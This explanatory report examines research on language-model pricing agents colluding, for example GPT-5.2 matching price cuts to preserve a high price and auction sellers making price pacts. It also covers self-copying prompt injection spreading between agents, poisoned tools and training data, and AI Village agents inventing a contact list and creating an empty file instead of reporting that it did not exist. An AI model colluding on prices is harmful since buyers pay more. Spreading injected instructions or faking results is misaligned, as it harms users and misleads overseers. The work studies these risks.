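If detection is certain, the threshold is still 5/9. It rises to 5/7 if the rival catches half of all cheats, and to about 0.93 if it catches one in ten. Both companies have to meet the threshold, because one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. The entry estimates the immediate and future profit from charging that price. After each round, the program moves the entry for the price it chose part of the way towards the profit it just earned plus the discount factor δ times the highest entry for the new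 pair of prices. It tries random prices often at first and less often over time. This method, called Q-learning, contains no instruction to cooperate or to punish.

Many later studies use the same market. Each unit costs a seller $1. A seller that charges p has an appeal of e^((2 − p)/0.25), and its share of customers is its appeal divided by 1 plus the total appeal of all sellers. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. If one seller charges the monopoly price, the other earns most by charging about $1.66. The profits at these prices put the patience threshold for collusion at about 0.39, and the programs had a patience of 0.95.

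Calvano and colleagues found that the programs settled above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment in 100 markets and found that prices ended up 73 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When one program cut its price, the other cut by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first program lost money overall.

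That is enforcement, since it makes cheating unprofitable, but it may not be a response to cheating itself. Tran and Yu also forced a program to raise its price for one round, which could only help its rival. The rival still cut its price, by about as much as it did in response to cheating. The programs seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices, and economists disagree about whether to call that punishment.

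The programs also needed a lot of training. In Tran and Yu's version, each pair played 2.5 million rounds, which would take about 285 years if the programs set one price an hour. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a real rival it had never trained against.

### German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

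Margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had only improved demand predictions, it should also have helped a station that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests that the software affected competition.

Quoted figures for the size of the increase differ because the drafts and the published article give different estimates, and because some figures cover every station with a competitor nearby while others cover only two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The figures are not interchangeable, but the pattern holds whichever one is right.

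The study cannot show how the software kept margins up. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have matched each other's prices so quickly that a cut no longer won many customers. Either would raise margins only when every station used the software. Keppo and colleagues instead conclude that sellers may need similar software to coordinate at all.

### Language models as sellers

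In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models in the same kind of market. Their main agents ran on GPT-4. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and rewrote two files every round, one for plans and one for insights. A session lasted 300 rounds, a tiny fraction of what the learning programs needed.

The agents charged more than the competitive price although nobody had told them to collude. The wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, but every wording led to prices above the competitive level. High prices also persisted when demand varied at random and when one seller had the better product.

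Fish and colleagues gave several pieces of evidence that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. The agents wrote about price wars in their plans, and they priced differently when the researchers replaced those plans. Each agent also charged more when its rival had charged more in the previous round, by about 10 cents for every extra dollar under one version of the instructions and about 2 cents under the other.

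The last of these is weak evidence of punishment, because prices can move together without it. In this market, a seller that cares only about the current round should also charge more when its rival does, since it can raise its price and still keep customers. Tran and Yu ran the same procedure with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it to ignore future profits. Those instructions gave it no reason to avoid starting a price war, but its prices followed its rival's about twice as closely as GPT-4's had. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it may still have been punishing its rival.

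### Auctions with a chat channel

The sellers in these experiments could only watch each other's prices, but those in the auctions that *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes could also talk. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all running on language models, and lasted eight rounds. Agents submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and the price of each trade was halfway between the two. Their instructions were to maximise profit. Sending messages was optional, and nothing suggested what the messages were for.

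Sellers in many games used the channel to agree on minimum prices or take turns winning. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and rated how illegal the conduct was on a scale up to 10.

| Share of games scored 7 or more | Models |
|---|---|
| **Over half** | Grok 4 (75%), DeepSeek R1 (71%), o4-mini (62%), Qwen-3 235B (57%), o3 (51%) |
| **30% to half** | Mistral Medium 3 (47%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (39%), Claude Opus 4 (36%), Claude Sonnet 4 (32%), Grok 3 Mini Beta (30%) |
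| **Under 30%** | DeepSeek V3 (26%), GPT-4o (23%), Grok 3 Beta (19%) |

The scores reflect how the judge rated what the agents said and did, not how much more the buyers paid. They also mix different kinds of conduct. When the designers stopped sellers from messaging each other, some sellers made pacts with buyers instead. One Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52, and the judge gave this 9 out of 10. The pact may have broken the spirit of a sealed auction, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are not fixing prices the way two sellers do.

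*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found stronger collusive tendencies when sellers could communicate directly than when they couldn't, which makes it more likely that the communication channel itself contributed. The tendency also varied with the model and with messages from authority figures that stressed oversight or urgency. Neither study forced a seller to break a pact to see what the others would do, so the pacts may have held because of a threat of retaliation or because breaking them never came up in any agent's reasoning.

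### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Real competitors may have different aims, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by running an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in Calvano's market. Each agent knew its costs and how much weight to give future profits (δ), but had to learn about demand from its own sales. "Patient" agents had a δ of 0.95 and "short-sighted" ones a δ of 0. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each row below averages ten runs.

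| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two short-sighted** | $1.47 | About 0% | 159 |
| **Two patient** | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| **Two patient, one without the rival's past prices** | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| **Three patient** | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| **Four patient** | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| **Five patient** | $1.51 | 3% | Did not settle |
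| **Two patient, one on a smaller model** | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| **One patient, one trained Q-learning program** | $1.51 | 2% | Did not settle |
| **The same, with the program still learning** | $1.58 | 8% | Did not settle |

The first four rows fit the theory. Short-sighted sellers compete, patient ones charge more, and a difference in patience or data brings the price down. In the run with unequal data that Keppo and colleagues plot, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other seller tested higher prices, got no response and settled at $1.55.

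Theory does not explain why one patient and one short-sighted seller still charged 10 per cent too much. In the plotted run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. Given the patient seller's price, the short-sighted seller would have made the most profit in that round by charging about $1.55. But by the market's formula, switching to that price would have raised its profit by less than 1 per cent, which an agent learning from its own sales could easily miss. Part of the high price may therefore come from imprecise pricing rather than collusion.

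The table understates the price increases for three or more sellers because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Extra sellers lower the competitive price, which under the demand formula is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases are about 46, 23 and 15 per cent, rather than 36, 11 and 3. Five sellers did struggle to settle on a price, as Keppo and colleagues conclude, but their customers still paid well above the competitive price.

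Three sellers charged $2.00, which is the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. It is also a round number and exactly twice the cost, so an agent using a crude rule of thumb might choose it too.

When one seller used a 14-billion-parameter model and the other used the 32-billion-parameter one, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended almost as high. The larger model tended to hold a steady price, and the smaller one gradually followed. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled, which Keppo and colleagues treat as a failure to collude. But when that program was still learning, the increase was 8 per cent, slightly larger than the 7 per cent with unequal data, which they classify as weakened collusion.

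A partial repeat of the experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs for each combination. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, compared with 36 per cent more when the agents differed in patience and 42 per cent more when they had unequal data. The order was similar to that in the first experiment, but the prices were less suited to raising profit. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. At $2.31, each would earn only about 7 per cent more than by competing, compared with about 51 per cent more at the monopoly price. Two short-sighted agents charged about $1.05, which is barely above cost and too low to maximise profit in the current round.

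### Forcing a seller to cheat

Sellers may keep prices high because they fear a price war, but they may also misjudge demand, like round numbers or copy a price they have just seen. As with the two weather companies that both charged $90, the way to tell is to change one seller's price and watch the other's. Tran and Yu's test does this in five steps:

1. Two agents set prices for many rounds.
2. The researchers copy the whole market, including each agent's history, its notes and the random numbers that will affect its later choices.
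3. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for one round. Its agent still writes its usual note, but the researchers replace the price.
4. Both markets continue, and the researchers compare the other seller's prices in the two.
5. They add up whether the cut raised the first seller's profit over the following rounds.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the researchers force one of them down to $1.63 in the copied market. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. If it charges $1.81 in both, its response is 0.

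Even a seller that maximises its current profit lowers its price when a rival does, by between 0.29 and 0.44 of the rival's cut in most of these tests, so a response above 0 is not enough to show punishment. Tran and Yu call a response punishment only when it is clearly larger than this profit-maximising response and the rival does not gain from the cut.

The comparison depends on the two copies behaving alike when nobody cheats. For models on the researchers' own machines, the copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. For models reached through OpenAI's service, they agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent, which makes those results noisier but does not bias them. The test can also miss some threats, because a seller that would react only to a large or repeated price cut might ignore a single small one.

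A second check tests whether the sellers are using rules of thumb. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, as if the sellers had switched to a currency worth a tenth as much. Sellers who understood their market would multiply their prices by ten too. Qwen3-32B's prices had been 96 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which looks like a nearly perfect cartel. After the change, they were only 25 per cent of the way there.

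### Which agents punished

The table gives the main results for pricing. A price level of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. In the first three rows, one seller was forced to cut its price to whatever level would earn it the most in that round. In the other rows, the forced cut was 10 per cent.

| Agent | Price level | Response to the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
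| **Q-learning programs** | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| **Qwen3-8B, told to punish cuts** | 1.01 | 1.72 | No |
| **Qwen3-8B, told only to maximise profit** | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| **GPT-5.2** | 1.23 | 1.01 | No clear gain or loss |
| **Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a seller that copied its last price** | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| **Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a seller that often cheated** | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

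The second row is a check on the method, which detected punishment where the researchers had ordered it. In the third row, Qwen3-8B charged far more than a monopolist would, earned less than it would have by competing, and hardly reacted when its rival undercut it, so a high price alone doesn't establish collusion.

Of nine language models that set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for undercutting it. The others were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-7B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2 used Fish and colleagues' procedure, with one file for plans and another for insights. Nine of its sixteen final plans included a rule to match a rival's lower price. In one plan, it gave the purpose as "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium".

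How closely GPT-5.2 matched price cuts depended on whether future rounds counted. Tran and Yu rebuilt a high-priced session with the same history and written plan, but told the model that only the current round counted. Its response to a cut fell from a full match to 0.40, about what a seller that ignored future rounds would do. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can strategically keep prices high without being trained or told to.

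GPT-5.2 was not good at reaching a profitable price, though. Only two of its eight sessions settled near the price a cartel would choose. One settled above the monopoly price, and others stayed low or had not settled by the end. The average profit was not clearly higher than under competition. Tran and Yu chose the two high-priced sessions for closer testing after seeing the results, so those tests provide little evidence about how often such sessions occur.

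The written plans of other models were less reliable. Some open models also mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but never waged a price war in the tests. In a separate asset market, Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents message each other. Most of the messages proposed acting together and none contained a threat. The other agents did not react when the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively. Messages about cooperation like those in the auctions can therefore occur without any enforcement.

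In the same trading market, Q-learning programs earned higher profits by accident. They earned 46 per cent of the extra profit that a cartel would bring, yet they never responded when one of them cheated, and cheating was profitable. Random orders from other traders sometimes made an aggressive order look like a bad choice, and the programs stopped placing such orders after a few unlucky results. Because both programs did this, both earned more.

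### The same price with and without a threat

The last two rows of the table are the clearest case against judging by prices. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. Trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge about 50 cents above its cost, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival did.

They then trained the model against a seller that always copied its last price. When the model cut its price, the rival charged less in the next round, so the model learned not to cut. It never learned to respond to a rival's cut, because this rival never cut first. When two copies of the trained model met, both charged $2, twice their cost. If one had cut its price by 10 per cent, it would have gained 39 per cent of one round's competitive profit, and the other would not have responded.

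In a third version, the model practised against a seller that undercut the monopoly price about half the time, and it learned to match its rival's last price. Two copies of this model also charged $2 and earned almost the same profit, but now if one copy cut its price, the other matched the full cut, and the cut lost money. An investigator with only the sales records could not have told the two pairs apart.

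The threat was weak. Cuts of up to 5 per cent raised profit even though the other seller matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lowered it. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its high price against a 10 per cent cut, two of them narrowly. The model had learned to match prices because matching was profitable against the cheating seller, and this habit enforced high prices only when the model was paired with a copy of itself.

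The model would have earned more in training if it had answered cheating with a price well below the competitive one, because the other seller then stopped cheating for ten rounds. But the model almost never tried this, at most 23 times in about 40,000 replies per run, so it had little chance to learn that it worked. When the researchers inserted such a reply in one case out of ten, the model learned it in all four runs, but in most runs it used the reply only in situations like those where it had practised. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to respond with a price war in 49 of 50 runs, with thirty times as much experience.

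### Whether the cause matters

Before Tran and Yu's work appeared, Keppo and colleagues had argued that it doesn't matter why a model keeps prices high, because high prices harm buyers whether the model reasons about price wars or follows a habit. They added that authorities can't know what executives are thinking either, but still act on what companies do. They concluded that measuring prices was the right approach for policy and the only feasible one for now.

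The first part of this argument is sound, because customers who pay $2 lose the same amount with either of Tran and Yu's trained pairs. Prices are the right measure of harm already done.

The claim about feasibility has held up less well. In the test of forced cheating, researchers observe what the agent does in a situation that would not otherwise have arisen, so they don't need to understand the model's inner workings. In a simulation, the test takes about as much computation as the original run.

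Knowing why prices are high also helps predict how long they will stay high. If the other sellers would not respond to a price cut, a seller that tries lower prices will profit and probably keep them. If the others would match the cut, it won't be profitable, and prices are likely to recover. Both trained pairs would count as colluding under Keppo and colleagues' own test, which is whether prices are stable and above the competitive level.

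In their experiment, the DeepSeek agents charged the competitive price when told to ignore the future and 22 per cent more when told to value it. Agents that simply favoured high numbers would have charged high prices under both instructions, as Qwen3-8B did in Tran and Yu's experiment. So the DeepSeek agents were probably considering the future when they set prices, but whether they would have punished a seller for undercutting the others remains untested.

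### Two sellers that use one model

Sellers might not need a threat to keep prices high if their prices come from the same source. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that take price recommendations from one language model, which it describes with two numbers. Propensity is how strongly the model tends to recommend a high price, and fidelity is how closely its recommendations follow that tendency. Retraining changes the propensity over time.

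Cao and Hu prove that the market always ends up competitive when fidelity is below a critical level. Above that level, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and the model's initial leaning determines which one the market reaches. In the collusive case, the model still occasionally recommends a low price, so the sellers' records do not look like those of a strict cartel. If fidelity is perfect, the sellers end up colluding fully from any starting point between the two extremes.

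A simplified calculation, which is not Cao and Hu's own, shows how such a threshold can arise. It uses the earlier profits of 15, 10 and 6, and assumes that a seller earns 2 if it charges the high price while its rival undercuts it. If m is the probability that both sellers receive the same recommendation, a high recommendation earns 10m + 2(1 − m) on average, and a low one earns 6m + 15(1 − m). The high recommendation earns more when m is above 13/17, or about 76 per cent. If retraining favours whichever recommendation earned more, a model that gives both sellers the same one often enough will learn to recommend high prices.

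Either seller could gain by ignoring the advice and undercutting the other. The price stays high because both sellers follow the model, without any punishment. A company might raise fidelity for innocent reasons, since settings that make a model's answers consistent and reproducible also make the answers it gives two sellers more alike.

Retraining less often also makes collusion more likely. If the provider waits for a large batch of data before each update, chance results average out, so a market that has started to move towards collusion is less likely to return to competition by luck. The probability of collusion approaches one as the batches grow.

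This mathematical result depends on retraining that keeps adjusting the model's pricing tendency. It does not show that any provider's model is above the threshold. Apart from the risk of high prices, a shared model can also make many companies fail at once.

Sellers could also use the same instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers the same strategic advice and had another language model rewrite it after each set of simulated markets. Tian forbade that model from using the advice to pass secret information. After three rewrites, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The advice also worked in new markets. Total profit hardly changed, because the sellers had charged high prices from the start. Two competing companies would have the same advice only if they bought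 it from the same supplier or copied it. Tian did not test whether either seller would have punished the other for cutting its price.

### What laboratory markets leave out

Companies have begun to give AI systems some control over real prices. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Air Lines, which has announced that it uses generative AI to set part of its domestic fares. Airline markets differ from the experimental ones in ways that could make collusion harder or easier.

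Most of the experiments have two sellers with one product each, the same costs and the same customers every round. Each seller usually sees its rival's exact price as soon as the round ends. Real sellers offer discounts, bundles and private quotes, so a rival may not know that anyone has undercut it. In the formula, that lowers ρ, so collusion requires more patience. New sellers cannot enter the experimental markets, and large customers cannot bargain or threaten to leave.

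These experiments also had no human managers. A manager who saw an agent lose half its customers might order a price cut after a day, even if the agent would have waited. But managers could also notice that high prices were profitable and let the agent keep them, even if they would never have dared to agree on those prices with a rival. No seller faced a fine or a lawsuit, either.

The choice of models also limits the results. Tran and Yu trained only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might discover price wars on their own. GPT-5.2 was the only advanced commercial model in their pricing tests. They tried the newer GPT-5.5 only in the trading market, where it competed almost exactly as theory predicts and did not punish.

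Applying their test to a company's working agent would require a copy of the agent and a realistic copy of its market. The company could supply a copy of its own agent, but it doesn't own its rival's agent, so the copy of the market would need a stand-in for it. An investigator could instead compare similar real markets in which one seller happened to cut its price and another did not, but the results would be less certain.

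## How failure spreads between connected systems

Two sellers that share a model may both overcharge, and both may break down on the same day. Failures can also reach many companies by other routes, such as a message passed between agents or a supplier that several companies need. In a cascading failure, a fault in one part causes failures in others, which cause further failures, until the loss far exceeds the first fault. Not all widespread failures are cascades, and a company that cuts its links to other companies protects itself against only some of these failures.

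### Four ways a failure reaches many companies

Contagion is the spread of an error or a hostile instruction from one connected system to the next. Suppose the weather company's agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and copies the text into its forecast notes. The logistics company's routing agent reads the notes, follows the instruction and repeats it in messages to agents at a port and two warehouses.

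A company can also fail because it loses a supplier. The weather company buys road temperatures from a firm that runs roadside sensors. If that firm's servers stop, the weather company can't produce forecasts, and the logistics company gets no ice warnings, even though nobody has sent it false information. If rival weather companies use the same sensors, switching to one of those companies won't help.

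Correlated failures can occur between systems that aren't connected. The logistics company and a haulier in another country have never dealt with each other, but their agents run on the same model. When the model makes a mistake on the night the clocks change, both companies send their lorries out an hour late.

Feedback occurs when agents react to the effects of their own combined actions. For example, if ice is forecast on the northern road, forty companies' routing agents might all send their lorries by the southern road. When that road jams, the agents switch to the northern road, which then jams instead. Each decision would have been sensible if only one agent had made it.

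| Mechanism | What carries the failure | Would blocking messages between the companies stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Contagion** | A message, a shared file or the output of a tool | Yes, if the block covers every link |
| **Loss of a supplier** | A service that stops | No |
| **Correlated failure** | Nothing, because the cause is already in each system | No |
| **Feedback** | Changes in traffic, prices or a shared resource | No |

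A single incident can involve several mechanisms. A hostile instruction might shut down the sensor firm, and a jam might follow when every routing agent falls back on the same old map.

### The arithmetic of contagion

Suppose each compromised agent has links to five sound agents, and each link has a 0.3 chance of passing the instruction on. Each compromised agent then compromises 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. Starting from one agent, the second step adds an average of 2.25 and the tenth adds about 58. The expected total after ten steps is about 171 compromised agents, including the first.

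If the chance falls by half, to 0.15, each case causes only 0.75 new ones. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

An outbreak can keep growing only if each case causes more than one new case on average. Close to that threshold, small changes have large effects. If each agent has links to three others, and each link has a 0.3 chance of spreading the failure, each case causes 0.9 new cases on average and the expected total is 10 cases. A fourth link raises the average to 1.2, which is enough for sustained growth, even though no agent has become easier to fool.

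Luck also matters, especially at the start. If each agent has five links and a 0.3 chance of passing the instruction along each one, the first agent passes it to nobody about 17 per cent of the time, and the outbreak dies out about 32 per cent of the time. A company that has seen two or three incidents die out therefore can't conclude that its network is safe.

The calculation assumes that every link leads to a new agent. Real companies share many of the same partners, so the failure spreads more slowly as fewer sound agents remain. It also assumes that the chance stays the same, which may be too optimistic for language models. They tend to defer to what other agents appear to agree on, so a claim that three agents already repeat may be more likely to convince a fourth. Reid and colleagues cite research on debates between agents in which one persuasive agent with a false answer lowered the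 group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### Instructions that copy themselves

One negotiating agent used prompt injection to extract its rival's final offer. Prompt injection can also spread between agents if the hostile text makes each one repeat it to the next, much as a computer virus copies itself. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old models.

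In one set of tests, Lee and Tiwari arranged agents in a chain where only the first agent read outside material, such as an email or a web page. They compared text that copied itself with text that did not. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, text that did not copy itself rarely affected more than two agents. Self-copying text spread further, though its success rate was about 20 per cent lower than when every agent saw the whole conversation.

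Copying was a disadvantage for stealing data in longer chains of agents with a shared conversation. The theft required several agents to find the data, pass it along and send it out. Text that did not copy itself did better, probably because the agents had one less task to get right.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. To start the outbreak, they overrode one agent's instructions. The text reached all 10 agents in about 5 turns and all 50 in about 11. A fivefold increase in population only roughly doubled the time, as exponential spread would suggest. The spread slowed once most agents were carrying the text.

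This result depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. On its own, the hostile text scored an average of 1.94, and the outbreak died out after about three turns. When the text also manipulated the scoring model, it scored 10 and the agents kept recalling it. A different memory system might have stopped the outbreak even if the agents were no better at recognising an attack.

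GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring hostile text, but when it did comply, it copied the text and carried out the attack more accurately. A more capable model can therefore lower the chance of infection but increase the damage from each case, so it doesn't necessarily make a network of agents safer.

A later test, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), tried 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents designed to resemble one in commercial use. Attacks succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time without special defences and 4.2 per cent of the time after four changes to the system's design. If those were the chances of an attack spreading across each of five links, the average number of new cases would fall from 1.56 to 0.21. This is only a rough guide, because an attack can succeed without spreading.

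Attackers can also adapt to defences. One defence that Lee and Tiwari tried stopped every attack at first, but after they changed the hostile text to get around it, 76 per cent of attacks succeeded. An instruction may also change by accident as agents rephrase it, which would make it harder for a filter to recognise.

### What the Moltbook counts measure

Such instructions also appear outside the laboratory, including on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook over 72 hours, from 28 to 31 January 2026. Its *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counts 506 attempted prompt injections, about one for every 39 posts. An agent that read 50 of the posts at random would have had roughly a 73 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

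A few accounts produced much of this activity. One published 60 of the 506 posts, and almost all 60 were identical. Another made 61 per cent of the attempts to get readers to run commands on the platform. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour".

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined a larger sample of 228,684 posts over seventeen days. It classed 1.48 per cent as explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal credentials or to make agents install untrusted software. Another 16.6 per cent were toxic or manipulative, although 10a Labs acknowledges that its manipulative category may be too broad. The two studies counted different things, so the lower figure does not mean that attacks became rarer.

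The 10a Labs researchers also found two spam campaigns, which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Because people can post through agent accounts, the researchers could not tell how much of the content agents had written. Who wrote a hostile instruction makes little difference to its effect on an agent that reads it, but this uncertainty makes the source harder to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one operator can cheaply run a fleet of agents and deny owning them.

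All these figures measure exposure. Simula concludes that manipulation between AI systems is "both effective and scalable", but its count of 506 attempts supports only the claim that it is scalable, because those attempts could have caused thousands of infections or none. To estimate whether an instruction would spread, researchers would also need to know how many agents read it, obeyed it and passed it on.

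### Errors without an attacker

Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. AI Village is a public experiment, run by the non-profit Sage, in which agents from several developers share a chat and file storage. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list.

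Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Reid and colleagues report that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stepped in to end it.

The false belief spread through a file as well as messages, and the agents' persistent memory preserved it. The group included models from two developers, so using different models did not prevent the spread. A company that monitored only the chat would have missed the empty file that made the list seem real.

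Later agents don't reliably correct earlier agents' mistakes. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third checked the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes they received. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a way to trace such mistakes by splitting each agent's answer into separate claims and scoring each one. Researchers can then see where a false claim enters a chain and whether a later agent repeats it, corrects it or introduces a new mistake.

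*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the results to predict how errors will spread through a whole system. The experiments support using this method to rank systems by how strongly they spread errors. The ranking is useful for choosing between designs, but it doesn't predict how much damage a particular mistake will do. Two companies applying the method to their combined system would have to share measurements of their own agents' weaknesses.

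### Common suppliers and common mistakes

A company that depends on several suppliers is less reliable than any one of them. If it needs five suppliers that each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five are available only about 95 per cent of the time, so at least one is unavailable for about 18 days a year.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. The logistics company might pay two forecasters without knowing that both buy data from the same sensor firm. It would then have two suppliers but still depend on one set of sensors. Companies rarely publish who supplies their suppliers, so the weakness may go unnoticed until the sensors stop.

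A supplier can also pass on something harmful while it keeps running. Many agents use tools from public catalogues, and an attacker who alters one popular tool can reach all its users. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which attacks succeeded through false tool descriptions on live MCP servers and through harmful text hidden in "skills", which are packages of instructions that add abilities to an agent. The skill attacks worked on four major agent frameworks. Harm can therefore spread through a shared supplier between companies that have no links to each other.

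Poisoned training data can have a similar effect. In another experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, researchers altered a small fraction of the examples used to train an agent. Under certain conditions, the model leaked confidential information more than 80 per cent of the time. The weakness survived further training, and every company that built an agent on that model would inherit it.

Correlated failures are harder to notice because the average failure rate can look normal. Suppose a hundred companies each run an agent that fails on 2 per cent of days, so that two agents fail on an average day. If the failures are independent, a few agents will usually fail each day, and other companies can take over the work. If all the agents share one fault, none fail on 98 per cent of days and all hundred fail together on the rest. A company that tested only its own agent could not tell these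 cases apart.

Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. So two companies that compare answers from different models will catch some mistakes, but agreement between the models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems.

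### When dense links help and when they harm

More links can make a group of companies safer or less safe, depending on the size of the loss. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi modelled banks that owe each other money. If a loss leaves one bank unable to pay its debts in full, the banks that lent to it lose money too, and some may fail in turn. When the banks' mutual debts are large enough, dense links protect the group from small losses but spread large ones.

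A simplified example shows why. Ten companies each have $10 in reserve, and one of them suffers a loss. If the loss exceeds its reserve, the company fails and passes the rest of the loss to the companies it owes. In a ring, each company owes money only to the next. In a dense network, each company owes the same amount to all the others. In the last column, the companies form two dense groups of five with no links between them.

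| Loss | Failures in a ring | Failures in one dense network | Failures in two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$45** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **$75** | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| **$150** | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the first company in the dense network loses $75, it absorbs $10 and passes on $65. Each of the other nine loses about $7, which its reserve can cover. If the first company loses $150, each of the other nine loses more than $15, so they all fail. The dense network works well until the loss exceeds the companies' combined reserves of $100. Separate groups limit the damage from a very large loss, but they prevent the five companies outside the affected group from helping to cover a loss of $75.

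The same reasoning applies to trade between AI networks when they owe each other money or take over each other's work. If one company's servers fail and nine partners share its jobs equally, each takes on only a ninth of them. But if the partners are already busy, the extra work may overload them all.

When nine companies share a $65 loss, each loses about $7, so extra links reduce the harm to each company. Extra links between AI agents instead spread a hostile instruction to more agents, and each one receives it in full. Those links can still help with factual errors, because an agent with several sources can compare them, provided the sources do not all repeat the same mistake.

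Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that the debts are fixed before the loss occurs. Banks in their model can't find new partners or refuse to deal with a weak one. AI agents can do both within seconds. This could contain a failure, or speed it up if every agent abandoned the same company at the first bad news.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Mutual dependence gives companies a reason to keep their agreements, but it also allows a failure to return to where it started. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

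1. Some nodes in network A fail at random, which cuts others off from A's largest group, so they fail too.
2. The partners of all these nodes in network B fail, which cuts off more nodes in B.
3. The partners of those nodes in A fail, and the process repeats until neither network loses any more.

Suppose both networks are very large and their nodes have an average of four random links within their own network. According to Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, if a random 38 per cent of one network fails, about 37 per cent of the nodes still work afterwards. If 39 per cent fails, almost none do. A single network with the same average number of links would still have about 54 per cent of its nodes connected after losing 39 per cent.

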